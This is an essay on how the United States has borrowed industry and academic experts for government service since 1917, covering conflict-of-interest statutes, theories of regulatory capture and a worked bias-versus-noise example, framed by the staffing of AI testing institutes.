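# Industry experts in government: wartime and peacetime programs and their effect on independent oversight

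## Four ways of bringing outside experts into government

Governments regularly take on work that their own staff do not know how to do, and one remedy is to borrow people temporarily from companies, universities and laboratories. The United States has done this on a large scale since 1917, bringing in business executives in both world wars, scientists in the Second World War, university researchers since the 1970s, and software engineers since 2014. These people brought skills that the civil service lacked, but many also kept ties to the field they came from while they made public decisions about it. Those ties matter a good deal if the government must later oversee the same field. Governments now face this problem again at the institutes they have set up to test advanced AI models, since many of the people able to test such models have worked for the companies that build them.

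The federal government borrows outside experts partly because of pay. Federal salaries follow fixed scales with a ceiling, and a senior executive or a good engineer can earn several times as much elsewhere. Few will move permanently, though some will come for a year or two. Borrowing is also faster than ordinary civil service recruitment, which takes months, while a war or a failed computer system requires people within weeks.

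The government's lack of industry knowledge is the harder problem. In 1915 a federal Committee on Industrial Preparedness set out to study what the Army and Navy would need. *U.S. Mobilization for World War I* (Kaufman and Schweikart, 2022) describes its main achievement as an inventory of plants able to make munitions. The government needed people from the industry to judge how quickly those plants could convert and what would delay them. According to a wartime press caption in the Truman Library, Donald Nelson, who ran American war production from 1942, defended his borrowed executives by telling senators that their knowledge of business was essential.

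### The four programs

The *dollar-a-year men* were business executives who served the government for a token dollar a year, usually while their companies kept paying them. About a thousand served in the First World War. Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street investor in charge of raw materials on a federal advisory commission, organized business representatives into "committees of the industries" that worked with the government on supply. From July 1917 a War Industries Board tried to coordinate the whole effort. It had little authority until the spring of 1918, when President Woodrow Wilson made Baruch its chairman and let him set priorities, requisition supplies and commandeer plants. Wilson ordered the board dissolved at the end of that year.

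The government brought back dollar-a-year appointments in World War II. In January 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Office of Production Management under William Knudsen of General Motors, who was paid a dollar a year. A year later Roosevelt replaced it with the War Production Board under Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears, Roebuck. During the Korean War the government revived the arrangement in a new legal form, service "without compensation", or WOC.

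Scientists came in through the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Roosevelt created in 1941 under the engineer Vannevar Bush. The official wartime manual *Emergency War Agencies* shows that it belonged to the same White House umbrella organization as the War Production Board. The OSRD signed contracts with universities and companies, whose own employees did the work, and put few researchers on the federal payroll. By the end of the war it had spent roughly half a billion dollars on radar, medicines such as penicillin and the early stages of the atomic bomb.

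In peacetime, the government borrows academics mainly through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. A person on an *IPA detail* works temporarily at a federal agency but stays an employee of a university, a nonprofit or another eligible body; ordinary companies cannot take part. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, notes in *National Science Foundation* that assignments may last up to four years. Agencies also lend staff to outside institutions. Between 1995 and 2000, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, lent out 45 people, 29 of them to universities.

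The people who come into government, whom the NSF calls *rotators*, matter more for oversight than those who go the other way, because they help decide who gets research money. The Partnership for Public Service's *IPA case study* describes terms of up to two years, renewable for two more, during which rotators recommend which proposals to fund and may, with approval, continue their own research. Bill Malyszka, an NSF personnel official, said in the case study that the arrangement lets the agency be "more agile in looking at emerging sciences".

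The US Digital Service began in 2014 as a crisis team, after the government's health insurance website failed at launch the year before. It hired engineers, designers and product managers for a *tour of duty*, a limited term of government employment after which they were expected to leave. By its tenth anniversary, it counted more than 700 recruits, over 100 of whom had stayed on in permanent posts, and more than 30 partner agencies. Its teams built a new website and a mobile app for veterans and helped launch a free tax-filing service that over 140,000 people used in its first year. In January 2025 the Trump administration took over the unit and renamed it the US DOGE Service.

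### Why the salary was one dollar

Agencies paid the token dollar because a law now known as the Antideficiency Act bars them from accepting "voluntary services", except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Congress was worried that someone would work for an agency without an agreed wage and later present a bill, leaving Congress under pressure to pay for work it never approved. A salary of one dollar prevents this because the person is then an employee at a wage that both sides have accepted. *Your link to Arnold Schwarzenegger and Mitt Romney* (Causey, 2014) repeats the usual explanation that such volunteers "must, by law, be paid something".

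The law prohibits "voluntary" service to the government but allows "gratuitous" service, a distinction Attorney General George Wickersham drew in 1913, four years before America entered the First World War. Voluntary service is work a person imposes on the government without any agreement, while gratuitous service is work a person does in an official post on the understanding that it is unpaid.

The Justice Department's legal advisers still apply the distinction. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Appointment of Uncompensated Special Attorneys Under 28 U.S.C. § 515* (2012) approves unpaid work if the person holds a regular appointment and Congress has not fixed a minimum salary for the post. It also advises a written agreement that no pay will follow. So the government could probably have taken many of its executives for nothing, and paying them a dollar was a cautious way to put their appointments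 beyond doubt. Caution was useful because unpaid service could break the law. Long afterwards, for example, GAO found that the Treasury had done so by using the unpaid services of four people it never meant to pay.

Dollar-a-year men also cost the government far more than their salaries. Time magazine reported that in the Second World War each one cost an average of $3,600 a year in expenses and travel, including a $10 allowance for every day on duty in Washington. They received a larger sum from industry. Another Time report described them as "still drawing industry's thousands", and a Senate committee under Harry Truman objected to this.

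### Conflicts of interest, capture and independence

An official has a *conflict of interest* when a private stake could influence a public decision. A purchasing officer who owns shares in a steelmaker has one when the steelmaker bids for a contract, even if she would have picked the same bidder without the shares. American ethics law handles such cases through disclosure, disqualification and divestiture, which the Congressional Research Service (2015) describes as the "three-D" method.

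Disclosure puts the stake on record. Disqualification, more often called *recusal*, means staying out of decisions that affect one's own interests or employer, so the purchasing officer hands the steel contract to a colleague. *Divestiture* means selling the stake on or before taking office, so she sells the shares and can defer the capital gains tax under a special tax rule. If neither is practical, the agency may grant a *waiver*, which lets the official act despite the conflict. The government guidance page *Resolving Conflicts of Interest* describes such cases, such as when no other employee can readily take over the work or when the property is tied up in a trust.

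A whole agency can also consistently favor the industry it oversees over the public in its decisions, which is called *regulatory capture*. An example is an aviation regulator that shelves one safety rule after another because airlines object, whatever its own engineers have found.

*Cultural capture* can happen without any payment, through shared outlook, status and acquaintance. A bank examiner who trained alongside bankers, admires them and hears mostly their account of risk may come to see that account as obviously right. People often connect capture with the *revolving door*, the movement of staff in either direction between an agency and the industry it oversees. Examples are a drug reviewer who leaves for a drug company and a company chemist who becomes a reviewer. This movement is easy to observe, but that does not show that it biases decisions, and much of the dispute over borrowed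 experts is about whether it does.

An agency has *oversight independence* if it can reach and publish unwelcome findings without permission from politicians or the industry it oversees. A crash investigator, for example, has it if neither the aircraft maker nor the transport department can block a report that blames them both.

An agency can be independent of industry without being independent of politicians, and the reverse. If the president can dismiss its director over an awkward report, the agency is exposed to political pressure even when its staff own no shares and have never worked in the industry. A fixed term that no president can cut short would protect the director from dismissal, but the agency would still be exposed to industry if it relied on the companies for its specialists and data. Recusal and divestiture address only private interests, so they don't help an official whose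 superior orders a report suppressed.

### The two criminal statutes

Two sections of the federal criminal code contain the main restrictions on conflicts of interest. Both took their present form in 1962, so the executives who served in government during the two world wars were subject to earlier versions.

Section 208 of title 18 bars an executive-branch official from working on a matter in which he knows he has a financial interest. The section, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (U.S. Code, 2009), covers recommendations, advice and investigations as well as final decisions, provided that the official takes part "personally and substantially". His financial interests include those of his spouse, his minor children, his general partners, any organization he serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, and any organization with which he is negotiating, or has an arrangement,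 about a future job. An official who violates the section can face criminal penalties.

Section 208 therefore affects borrowed experts very unevenly. If a scientist remains on her university's staff during a federal assignment, the rule treats the university's financial interests as her own. It does the same with the company's interests for an executive whose company has promised him his old job back. It attributes none of the company's interests to an executive who has resigned and sold his shares and has no such promise, even if he still thinks like his former colleagues. Because the rule covers money and employment, it leaves out cultural capture almost entirely.

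There are several ways around the prohibition. The appointing official can grant a written waiver in advance after finding the interest too small to be likely to affect the person's integrity. The Office of Government Ethics, which supervises ethics rules across the executive branch, can exempt whole classes of interest as too remote or too trivial. The test is looser for members of advisory committees, because the appointing official may certify that the need for the person outweighs the potential conflict.

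Section 209 bars anyone but the government from paying a federal official for doing a federal job. Both a company that tops up the salary and the official who accepts the money commit an offense. The Office of Government Ethics page *Supplementation of Salary* gives the example of a highly paid executive who enters government. Her old firm may not make up the difference between her former pay and her federal salary.

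The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* allows wide exemptions. Officials may stay in a former employer's pension, health insurance or profit-sharing plan. Company employees on a formal exchange scheme may keep their company pay. The section does not apply to "special government employees", who are temporary staff such as part-time advisers, or to officials who serve without pay.

Under that last exemption, an executive who draws no federal salary may keep receiving everything her company paid her before, while an executive on a full federal salary may not take any extra pay from her company for the work. The basic dollar-a-year arrangement thus remains lawful. Section 208 still bars the unpaid executive from acting on matters that affect her company, unless she has a waiver or an exemption. During the Korean War the government loosened even that restriction. *Executive Order 10182*,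 in the Truman Library's collection, let agency heads appoint people "of outstanding experience and ability" without pay and set rules for exempting them from several conflict-of-interest statutes.

### The programs compared

On the points that bear most on divided loyalty, the four programs compare as follows.

| | Dollar-a-year men | Wartime scientists (OSRD) | IPA details at the NSF | US Digital Service, 2014–2024 |
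|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid the person | Usually the company; the government added a dollar and expenses | Mostly the university or company, out of federal contract money | The home institution and the NSF together; the home share is at least 10% for full-time assignments | The government |
| Did a job wait at home? | Usually | Usually | Yes | Not as part of the program |
| What the person could decide | Priorities, materials, orders to industry | Which research to pursue and who should do it | Recommendations on which proposals to fund | Design of agencies' software and services |
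| Did decisions touch the home employer? | Often | Often | Potentially, since universities apply for grants | Seldom, mainly through purchases of technology |
| Who checked from outside | Congress; in the Second World War, the Truman Committee | The president, and Congress through the budget; secrecy limited other scrutiny | GAO and the NSF's inspector general | Congress and GAO |

The Digital Service has the cleanest record in the table, partly because of its pay rules and at least as much because of the nature of its work. An engineer who repairs a benefits website seldom has to make a decision that her last employer would pay to influence.

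### Building, buying, funding and regulating

Outside experts can do four different kinds of work for government. They can *build* things, as the OSRD's contractors did with radar and the Digital Service did with websites. They can *buy* things, as Baruch's board did for the United States and its allies. They can *fund* work that other people propose and carry out, as the rotators do. Or they can *regulate* private firms by setting rules, inspecting the firms and punishing violations.

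Mistakes are easier to detect in some of these jobs than in others. Users notice a website crash the same day. An auditor can compare what a buyer paid with what others paid, and a scientist whose proposal loses to a weaker one has good reason to complain. An inspector's leniency may go unnoticed until there is an accident, and perhaps even after one. A program can therefore have an excellent record at building things but offer little evidence on whether the same people would make good inspectors.

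None of the four programs had regulation as its main purpose, though the wartime production boards came closest. Purcell (2021), in *War Production Board*, lists regulating industrial output and banning nonessential products among that board's powers. But the board used these powers to get weapons made, with the companies as its partners, and protecting the public from those companies was not its job.

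These programs therefore affected oversight partly indirectly, through people and habits that outlasted the original task. Some of the wartime atomic scientists went on to advise the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to regulate the technology they had helped to create. Similarly, Kaufman and Schweikart argue that business managers and officials who worked together during the First World War came to appreciate each other's methods, and that big business and government remained on friendly terms until the Great Depression. This may show that officials learned how industry works, or that they came to see matters as industry did. The history of the war years alone gives little basis for choosing between these interpretations.

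## Three views of what insiders do to oversight

Some scholars of regulation argue that insiders carry the industry's interests into an agency. Others argue that an agency without insiders is weaker because it can't check what companies tell it. A third group thinks both happen, and that the result depends on the official's powers and on which ties to the industry he keeps. Nearly all of this work is about career regulators, so applying it to people on loan takes care.

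### Insiders capture the agency

Capture theory grew out of disappointment with the independent commissions that Congress created from 1887 onward to regulate railroads and, later, other industries. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a "life cycle" that such commissions tend to follow. Congress sets one up after a long public campaign against some abuse. The young commission is energetic but inexperienced, and the industry has better lawyers. The public then loses interest because there is now a law, while the companies keep following the commission's work because its decisions affect their profits every year. The commissioners tire of constant fights and settle into managing the industry's affairs alongside the companies. In old age, the commission mostly protects the companies it was supposed to restrain.

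In Bernstein's life cycle account, an industry can capture an agency without bribery if the agency depends on outside support and the public stops watching it while the industry keeps watching. Bernstein quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the railroad commission. Olney expected the commission, as it aged, "to take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that scholars have relied too heavily on this letter. It contains one interested lawyer's prediction and doesn't prove that the commission behaved that way. Bernstein's life cycle also runs in only one direction, whereas in Weingast's (1978) rival model a captured agency can recover once a large group of voters starts to care about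 the issue again.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler dropped the idea of gradual decline and argued that industries usually get the regulation they want from the beginning: "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". The article became the classic statement of capture theory, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

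Stigler began with the government's power to compel people, which no company has. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products and fix prices. His main example was the quotas on imported oil, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year. He thought the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners, while the quotas kept the benefit with existing ones.

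Voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little. Learning how oil quotas work and voting on that basis would take a consumer more effort than the possible savings are worth, whereas the industry has a great deal to gain. If a legislator turns down ten large industries, they will all soon be helping an opponent. The industry can reward politicians with votes, campaign money and perhaps private business. Stigler suspected that so many politicians are lawyers because a company can legitimately send work to a legislator's law firm. A 2021 ProMarket essay on the article's influence includes jobs after politics among the rewards.

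Stigler's evidence was suggestive and rather uneven. In the early 1930s, states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railroads. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railroads mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to cover well at the time, and where the roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He ran a similar test on when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations, but admitted that the results were not robust. Another ProMarket essay, a fifty-year retrospective, lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness.

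In Stigler's theory, it hardly matters who staffs an agency. He thought that blaming the railroad commission for favoring railroads was like blaming a grocery chain for selling groceries. Reformers would achieve nothing by preaching to the commissioners. They would have to change the commission's political support and reward commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". If he is right, an agency that replaces its insiders with outsiders but leaves the rewards alone will soon behave much as it did before.

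Writers who worry about staffing say a person's career can bias his decisions through loyalty to a past employer, hope of a future job, or an outlook he shares with the industry.

The simplest view is that insiders remain loyal to their past employers. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, quotes an employee at the Lake Charles, Louisiana, office of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling. The employee said that almost all the inspectors there had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had been friends with people in the industry all their lives. An inspector in that position may expect no reward and still find it hard to cite an old friend for a violation.

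The prospect of a later industry job works more like a payment. A regulator earns the same salary whatever he decides, so it gives him no reason to favor anyone. Brezis and Weiss (1997) reason that a company can offer him a later job at a higher wage than he could get elsewhere, which they call an implicit bribe. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz 2023) explains why such a job may work better than an actual bribe. No court will enforce a promise to reward a lenient official, so he has to trust the company. A company must hide its bribes, so the next official never learns that it keeps its word. If it hires former officials, everyone at the agency can see which colleagues did well. The company can also defend the hire by pointing to the person's skill, and since nobody has to discuss a deal, a whistleblower has nothing to report. *Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*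 (Mahoney 2025) argues that these jobs became a more important form of payment after changes in Congress made it harder for industries to obtain regulation that protected cartels.

For people on loan, the past employer and the future employer are often the same. A rotator whose university is holding her post, or a dollar-a-year man on leave from his company, already has a job to return to.

The shared outlook is harder to identify, and Kwak, a law professor, made the most careful attempt. He asked why federal regulators gave banks so much of what they wanted in the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when there was little sign of bribery. One of his cases began in 1992, when Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was in court, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main supervisor of national banks, proposed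 a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business. Twenty-five states supported Smiley and fifteen supported the bank. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank.

Kwak argues that regulators kept finding the industry's arguments more convincing because people give more weight to the views of those they identify with, look up to, or know personally. He does not say that the regulator was corrupt, or even that its rule was clearly wrong. One can argue that credit gets cheaper when a bank doesn't have to follow fifty sets of fee rules.

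On identity, he cites an experiment with officers in training in the Swiss military, who trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random. He says that regulators and bankers in finance are often the same people at different points in their careers, and that 148 former employees of financial agencies registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. He also describes a visit to a large financial institution by the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An employee of the bank's own regulator told an executive, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive introduced himself, taking the employee for a member of the team.

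Status can be just as arbitrary. In another experiment Kwak describes, researchers gave some participants a "star", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but really almost at random. Other players then offered those participants more money in a bargaining game. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and by the 1990s they also had Nobel-winning economists on their side. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and an untested theory that famous people endorsed.

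Officials form relationships with the people who come to see them. The head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, said early in 2011 that more than 90 percent of 475 recent meetings were probably with large institutions or corporations. Consumer groups could win attention while Congress was debating financial reform, but they couldn't visit the agencies every month afterwards. Officials find it harder to hurt people they see often, and this is equally true of those who have never worked in the industry and never intend to.

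A ban on hiring bankers would only partly solve the problem Kwak describes, because much depends on who wants the job. He contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who already want to protect the environment. His theory is very hard to test, as he admits. In Kwak (2013), *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, he says the hard part of the work was telling cultural capture apart from ordinary ideology, since a regulator may simply believe in free markets. He still thinks it would be a mistake to guard only against influence that leaves evidence.

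### Oversight fails without insiders

People who want more insiders in government start from the same information problem but draw the opposite conclusion. A regulator has to judge claims such as "this design is safe" or "this rule would put us out of business". The company has the data and employs most of the people who understand it. If nobody at the agency can check a claim, the agency can accept it on trust, reject it blindly, or spend years finding out. They argue that an agency that keeps out everyone with industry experience becomes more dependent on industry, because it gets all its knowledge from the companies' representatives.

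In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the 2014 book, Moss and Carpenter draw on the political scientist Nolan McCarty's model of complex policy. In his model, regulators in a complicated field need specialized information that only business has. Their agency can therefore look captured, with decisions that seem to favor industry, even though they are trying to serve the public. Relying on the companies may even be their best choice if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated.

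Some of Kwak's own argument supports this side. He expects cultural capture to matter most when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it, since officials then rely on people they trust. He also cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner on "information capture". An agency must consider every submission it receives, so an industry can swamp its staff with technical material. An engineer who spent ten years writing such material for a company could probably tell quickly which parts mattered.

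The prospect of industry jobs can also affect whom an agency is able to hire. De Chiara and Schwarz, though they take capture seriously, note that regulators may accept a lower salary if they expect a well-paid job in industry later. An agency that closed off those jobs would have to pay more for the same people, which is difficult under fixed government salary scales.

The claim that the prospect of a career in industry can make regulators better comes from economic models published in the 1990s. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, finds three ways this could happen. One is that a regulator who hopes to work in industry has a reason to learn its business, which also makes her better at her present job.

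The second view is that she has a reason to be tough. Companies can't observe her ability directly, but they can see whether she finds violations. An inspector who never finds one may be lenient or incompetent, and a company that wants a good expert has no reason to hire an incompetent one. So she may enforce the rules more aggressively to show her ability.

Che's third result is that, under some conditions, a government could do better by tolerating some collusion than by stamping it out. Inspectors who are willing to sell their silence have nothing to sell until they find a violation, so the prospect of a deal makes them search harder. Sometimes the deal falls through and the evidence comes out. This is a theoretical argument about incentives, and an official would find it hard to defend before a congressional committee.

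Salant's *Behind the Revolving Door* (1995) examines how to get public utilities to invest. A power company that builds a plant relies on the regulator to let it recover the cost through its prices. Once the plant is built, the regulator can please customers by refusing, and a company that expects this will build less. In Salant's model, the incentive to invest is weakest when managers and regulators serve limited terms that end at the same time, because neither will be there later to reward or punish the other. Staggered terms and later jobs in industry can strengthen the incentive, since each side then cares how the other will respond to what it does now.

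These models show what could happen but not how often it does. Che's inspector is tough because companies value the skill that toughness reveals. This is plausible if the new employer wants someone to find its own violations before the government does, and less plausible if it wants a friendly voice at the agency. The incentive is also weaker for people who already have their next job. A rotator with a university post waiting has little need to impress anyone, whereas an engineer on a tour of duty will soon be looking for work. Brezis, writing alone twenty years after her paper with Weiss, models a market in "bureaucratic capital", the value that officials build up in office and can later sell. She concludes that the revolving door leads to too much of it and slows economic growth, even when everything is within the law.

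### The effect depends on powers and ties

If both sides have a point, it would help to know which ties weaken oversight, and in which kinds of work. The sociologists Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite put such questions to Australian nursing home inspectors. In *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), they found that what people call capture was three separate things: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the particular problems homes faced in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness about enforcement. An inspector could score high on one and low on the others.

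The three also had different causes. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough, but a past job did not predict identification or sympathy with the industry. The hope of getting an industry job predicted both. This is one study of attitudes, in a single industry and country, and I would not rest an ethics code on it. It does suggest that a ban on hiring former managers and a ban on leaving for industry would treat different problems, so an agency that adopted only one could be left with the other problem.

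Carpenter and Moss want to change the question from whether an agency is captured to how far. For them, an agency counts as captured only if the industry bent its decisions through its own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore meet three tests:

- set out an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's
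- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have caused a good part of the shift

Evidence that a company benefited from a rule is not enough to prove capture, because every rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss think Stigler's followers were wrong to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss accept that their own standard is high enough to miss some real cases.

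Checking the evidence can clear an agency suspected of favoring industry. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and historians often blamed the established stations because they had an obvious interest in keeping competitors out. Moss and Carpenter report that a closer look at the record turned up essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

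Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the benefit lost through the industry's influence. If B − K − C is above zero, capture is weak: the public would gain from reducing it, but is still better off with the regulation than without it. If the result is below zero, capture is strong, and the government should replace or scrap the regulation. For example, if the benefits are 10 and the costs are 4, the public is still 3 ahead after losing 3 to industry influence, but 1 behind after losing 7. Moss and Carpenter suspect that capture in most agencies is weak at worst. An agency could then reasonably accept some influence from its insiders, as long as their knowledge adds more to B than their ties add to C.

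De Chiara and Schwarz ask when it makes sense to stop officials from taking industry jobs. In their model, a company wants to launch a product that would earn it G. With probability q, the product is unsafe and would do damage D to other people. An expert at the agency looks for evidence of danger and can sometimes hide what he finds. If he reports nothing, the government approves the product.

Suppose, for illustration, that G is 10, D is 30 and q is one in five, which fits the model's conditions. With honest experts, the government blocks the one product in five that is unsafe, and society gains an average of 8 per product, counting the company's profit. With experts who always keep quiet, the government approves everything, and the average gain falls to 10 − 6 = 4. The company's average profit rises from 8 to 10, so it would pay up to 2 per product for the experts' silence, even though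 society loses 4 per product.

Whether a company can buy an expert's silence by promising him a job depends on how often it deals with the agency. A company that needs a single approval has no reason to keep its promise afterwards, and neither does one that cares little about the future. The expert knows this, so the government can safely let him take any job he likes. A ban in these cases would save nothing, and it would stop useful knowledge from moving into industry and force the agency to pay higher salaries. The dangerous case is a patient company that deals with the agency all the time, because it wants to protect its reputation for rewarding friends.

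Even then, De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a conditional ban to a complete one. They would bar the expert from joining the company only if he had reported no evidence against it. He could then no longer earn a job by staying silent, but could still take one if he had reported a problem. The rule is hard on honest experts who had nothing to find, and with the numbers above that would be most of them. It also gives a company that can influence the safety of its product a reason to invest too little in safety, because it can hire more experts if the product has faults. They also find that a government may do better with less able experts, since a company has less to gain from capturing someone who would probably not have found the problem anyway.

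Recent research on officials who move to industry also favors rules that vary by agency. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo report that 495 of 6,430 directors and executives at the largest American public companies had come from government. Only 128 of the 495 had moved within the sector where they had worked as officials. Many came from the military or the Federal Reserve, and few or none from the Environmental Protection Agency. These figures cover only people who reached the top of large companies, and they measure movement, not favoritism. Still, a single rule would mostly restrict people who had never overseen their new employer's industry.

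### Bias against noise: a worked example

The trade-off between an expert with industry ties and an independent official who knows less can be quantified. If both estimate how dangerous a product is, the insider's estimates vary little because she knows the field, but they are too low on average. The outsider's estimates are right on average but have larger random errors.

A standard way to score an estimate is to square its distance from the truth. Write the estimate as the truth plus a fixed bias b plus a random error with an average of zero and a variance of v. Squaring the total error and averaging gives

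expected squared error = b² + v

because the term that multiplies the bias by the random error averages out to zero. Give the insider a bias of 1.5 and a noise variance of 1, and she scores 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Give the outsider no bias and a noise variance of 4, and he scores 4. Lower is better, so if the agency can have only one judge, it should choose the insider, despite her bias.

The answer changes when the agency can average several judges' estimates. If their random errors are independent, averaging n estimates divides the noise variance by n but does not reduce a bias that all the judges share.

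| Who judges | Squared bias | Noise variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insider | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 |
| One outsider | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Four insiders | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Four outsiders | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two insiders and two outsiders | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| One insider and three outsiders | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Four outsiders do much better than four insiders, and even two outsiders beat two insiders (2 versus 2.75). The best panel of four includes one insider, because her steadier judgment slightly outweighs the small bias she adds to the average.

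The model assumes that the outsiders make independent mistakes, but they won't if they all rely on the same company data. If the data give the four outsiders the insiders' bias of 1.5, their score rises to 3.25, worse than the insiders' 2.5. Defenders of insiders say roughly this happens to an ignorant agency. The model also assumes that the panel takes a plain average. If Kwak is right about status, the three outsiders may defer to the insider, giving the agency nearly all of her bias.

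Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but missing a real danger can do far more harm than delaying a safe product. The example also assumes that everyone reports what they honestly believe. Adding more accurate judges does not solve the problem of an official who knows the truth and hides it for the sake of a job.

### Where the views disagree

The first disagreement is over whether it matters that an official's old company keeps paying him. Harry Truman and Donald Nelson took opposite sides on this, and capture theorists are also divided. Stopping the pay should help if Stigler is right that rewards drive decisions, but if Kwak is right, a former executive will keep thinking like one after the pay stops.

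People who build a technology and then regulate it know where it is likely to fail, but they also have reasons to want it to succeed. Bernstein, in *The Regulatory Process* (1961), thought the line between regulating an industry and promoting it could blur or disappear while the technology was new and changing fast. He also noted that where safety is the main concern, an agency's idea of the public interest tends to be close to the company's own interest, because no company wants to build an unsafe reactor. That could be a reason to trust the builders, or it could describe how regulators stop watching them.

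Ethics rules mostly cover money and employment, so they should work well if those are the source of the trouble but poorly if the source is a shared outlook. De Chiara and Schwarz would tie the restrictions to what the official reported, which ordinary ethics rules don't do.

Politicians may threaten oversight at least as much as industry does, although most capture theory assumes the threat comes from industry. Moss and Carpenter describe research on mine safety in which political appointees changed how strictly the agency enforced the rules, beyond any influence from the mining companies. They also report that some of the pressure on the Minerals Management Service to favor the oil industry came from voters and elected legislators.

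The theories make conflicting predictions about how the prospect of an industry job affects regulators. Che's model implies that officials who later join industry may be tougher than their colleagues, while De Chiara and Schwarz expect leniency toward companies that deal with the agency often. Researchers have found both patterns, according to an overview by Chicago Booth. The two can coexist, since an official can be strict with most companies to build a reputation and lenient with the one she hopes will hire her.

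## Does pay from a former employer change decisions? The dollar-a-year men

The dollar-a-year men are a good test of whether company pay affects an official's decisions, because many of them drew a full company salary while they helped decide how the government would treat their own industry. If the salary influenced such a man, he should have favored the company that paid it, even over its close rivals, whereas cultural capture should have led him to favor the kind of company he used to run. People who argued about these men at the time seldom distinguished these two influences.

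### Suppliers on the government's side, 1917–1918

In August 1916 Congress created the Council of National Defense, a committee of six cabinet secretaries, to plan the economic side of a war. Seven outsiders on its Advisory Commission did most of the practical work, including Baruch and Howard Coffin, vice president of the Hudson Motor Car Company. Coffin is an example of what an industry man could contribute. *Warhogs*, a history of war profits (Brandes 1997), recounts that about two weeks before the United States declared war, he warned that no American warplanes could go abroad until 1918. He expected engines to be the main obstacle and correctly predicted shortages of wood and cloth.

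The commission's industry committees had suppliers advise the government on its purchases. Elbert Gary, who ran U.S. Steel, the largest seller of steel, headed the steel committee. These men could get quick results. In March 1917 Baruch persuaded the copper producers to sell the Army and Navy 45 million pounds for under 17 cents a pound, about half the market price. But that was a small order that earned the companies a lot of goodwill, and by September the government had agreed to pay 23.5 cents a pound for much larger amounts.

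Congress restricted the arrangement in August 1917. Section 3 of the Lever Act, a food and fuel law, made it a crime for anyone acting for the government, paid or unpaid, to solicit a contract for a company in which he had a financial interest. An adviser who only recommended such a contract had to disclose his interest in writing first. Offenders faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

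The clause expressly covered advisers, which made the old committees very hard to defend, and the council dissolved them. The War Industries Board then built up commodity sections, one for each group of goods, whose staff answered to the government. Each industry chose a separate "war service committee", usually with help from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, to deal with its section. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, counts 57 industry committees on the board. Section chiefs often came from the trades they now dealt with, so the change did little to alter their outlook, but they were now supposed to speak only for the government.

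The clause didn't stop Edward Deeds, a businessman from Dayton, Ohio, who took charge of aircraft production. As Brandes tells it, Deeds had been earning $85,000 a year and at first declined to serve because his investments might look like a conflict of interest. He agreed to serve for a dollar a year after Coffin assured him that nobody would question them. He held 30,000 shares in United Motors, which owned the Delco ignition system. On his appointment he put the shares in his wife's name, which he later called a genuine divestment. He then awarded the Packard Motor Car Company a large contract for aircraft engines that required Delco ignition systems.

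A special commission under Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice, recommended prosecuting Deeds. John Ryan, the director of the Air Service, replied that Deeds's contribution to the war outweighed any technical violations, and Secretary of War Newton Baker distrusted the inquiry, so Deeds was never tried. This is the clearest case from either world war of a decision that benefited a particular company in which the official had a stake. Because that stake was his shares, a ban on company salaries would have made no difference. Section 208 would now treat his wife's shares as his own.

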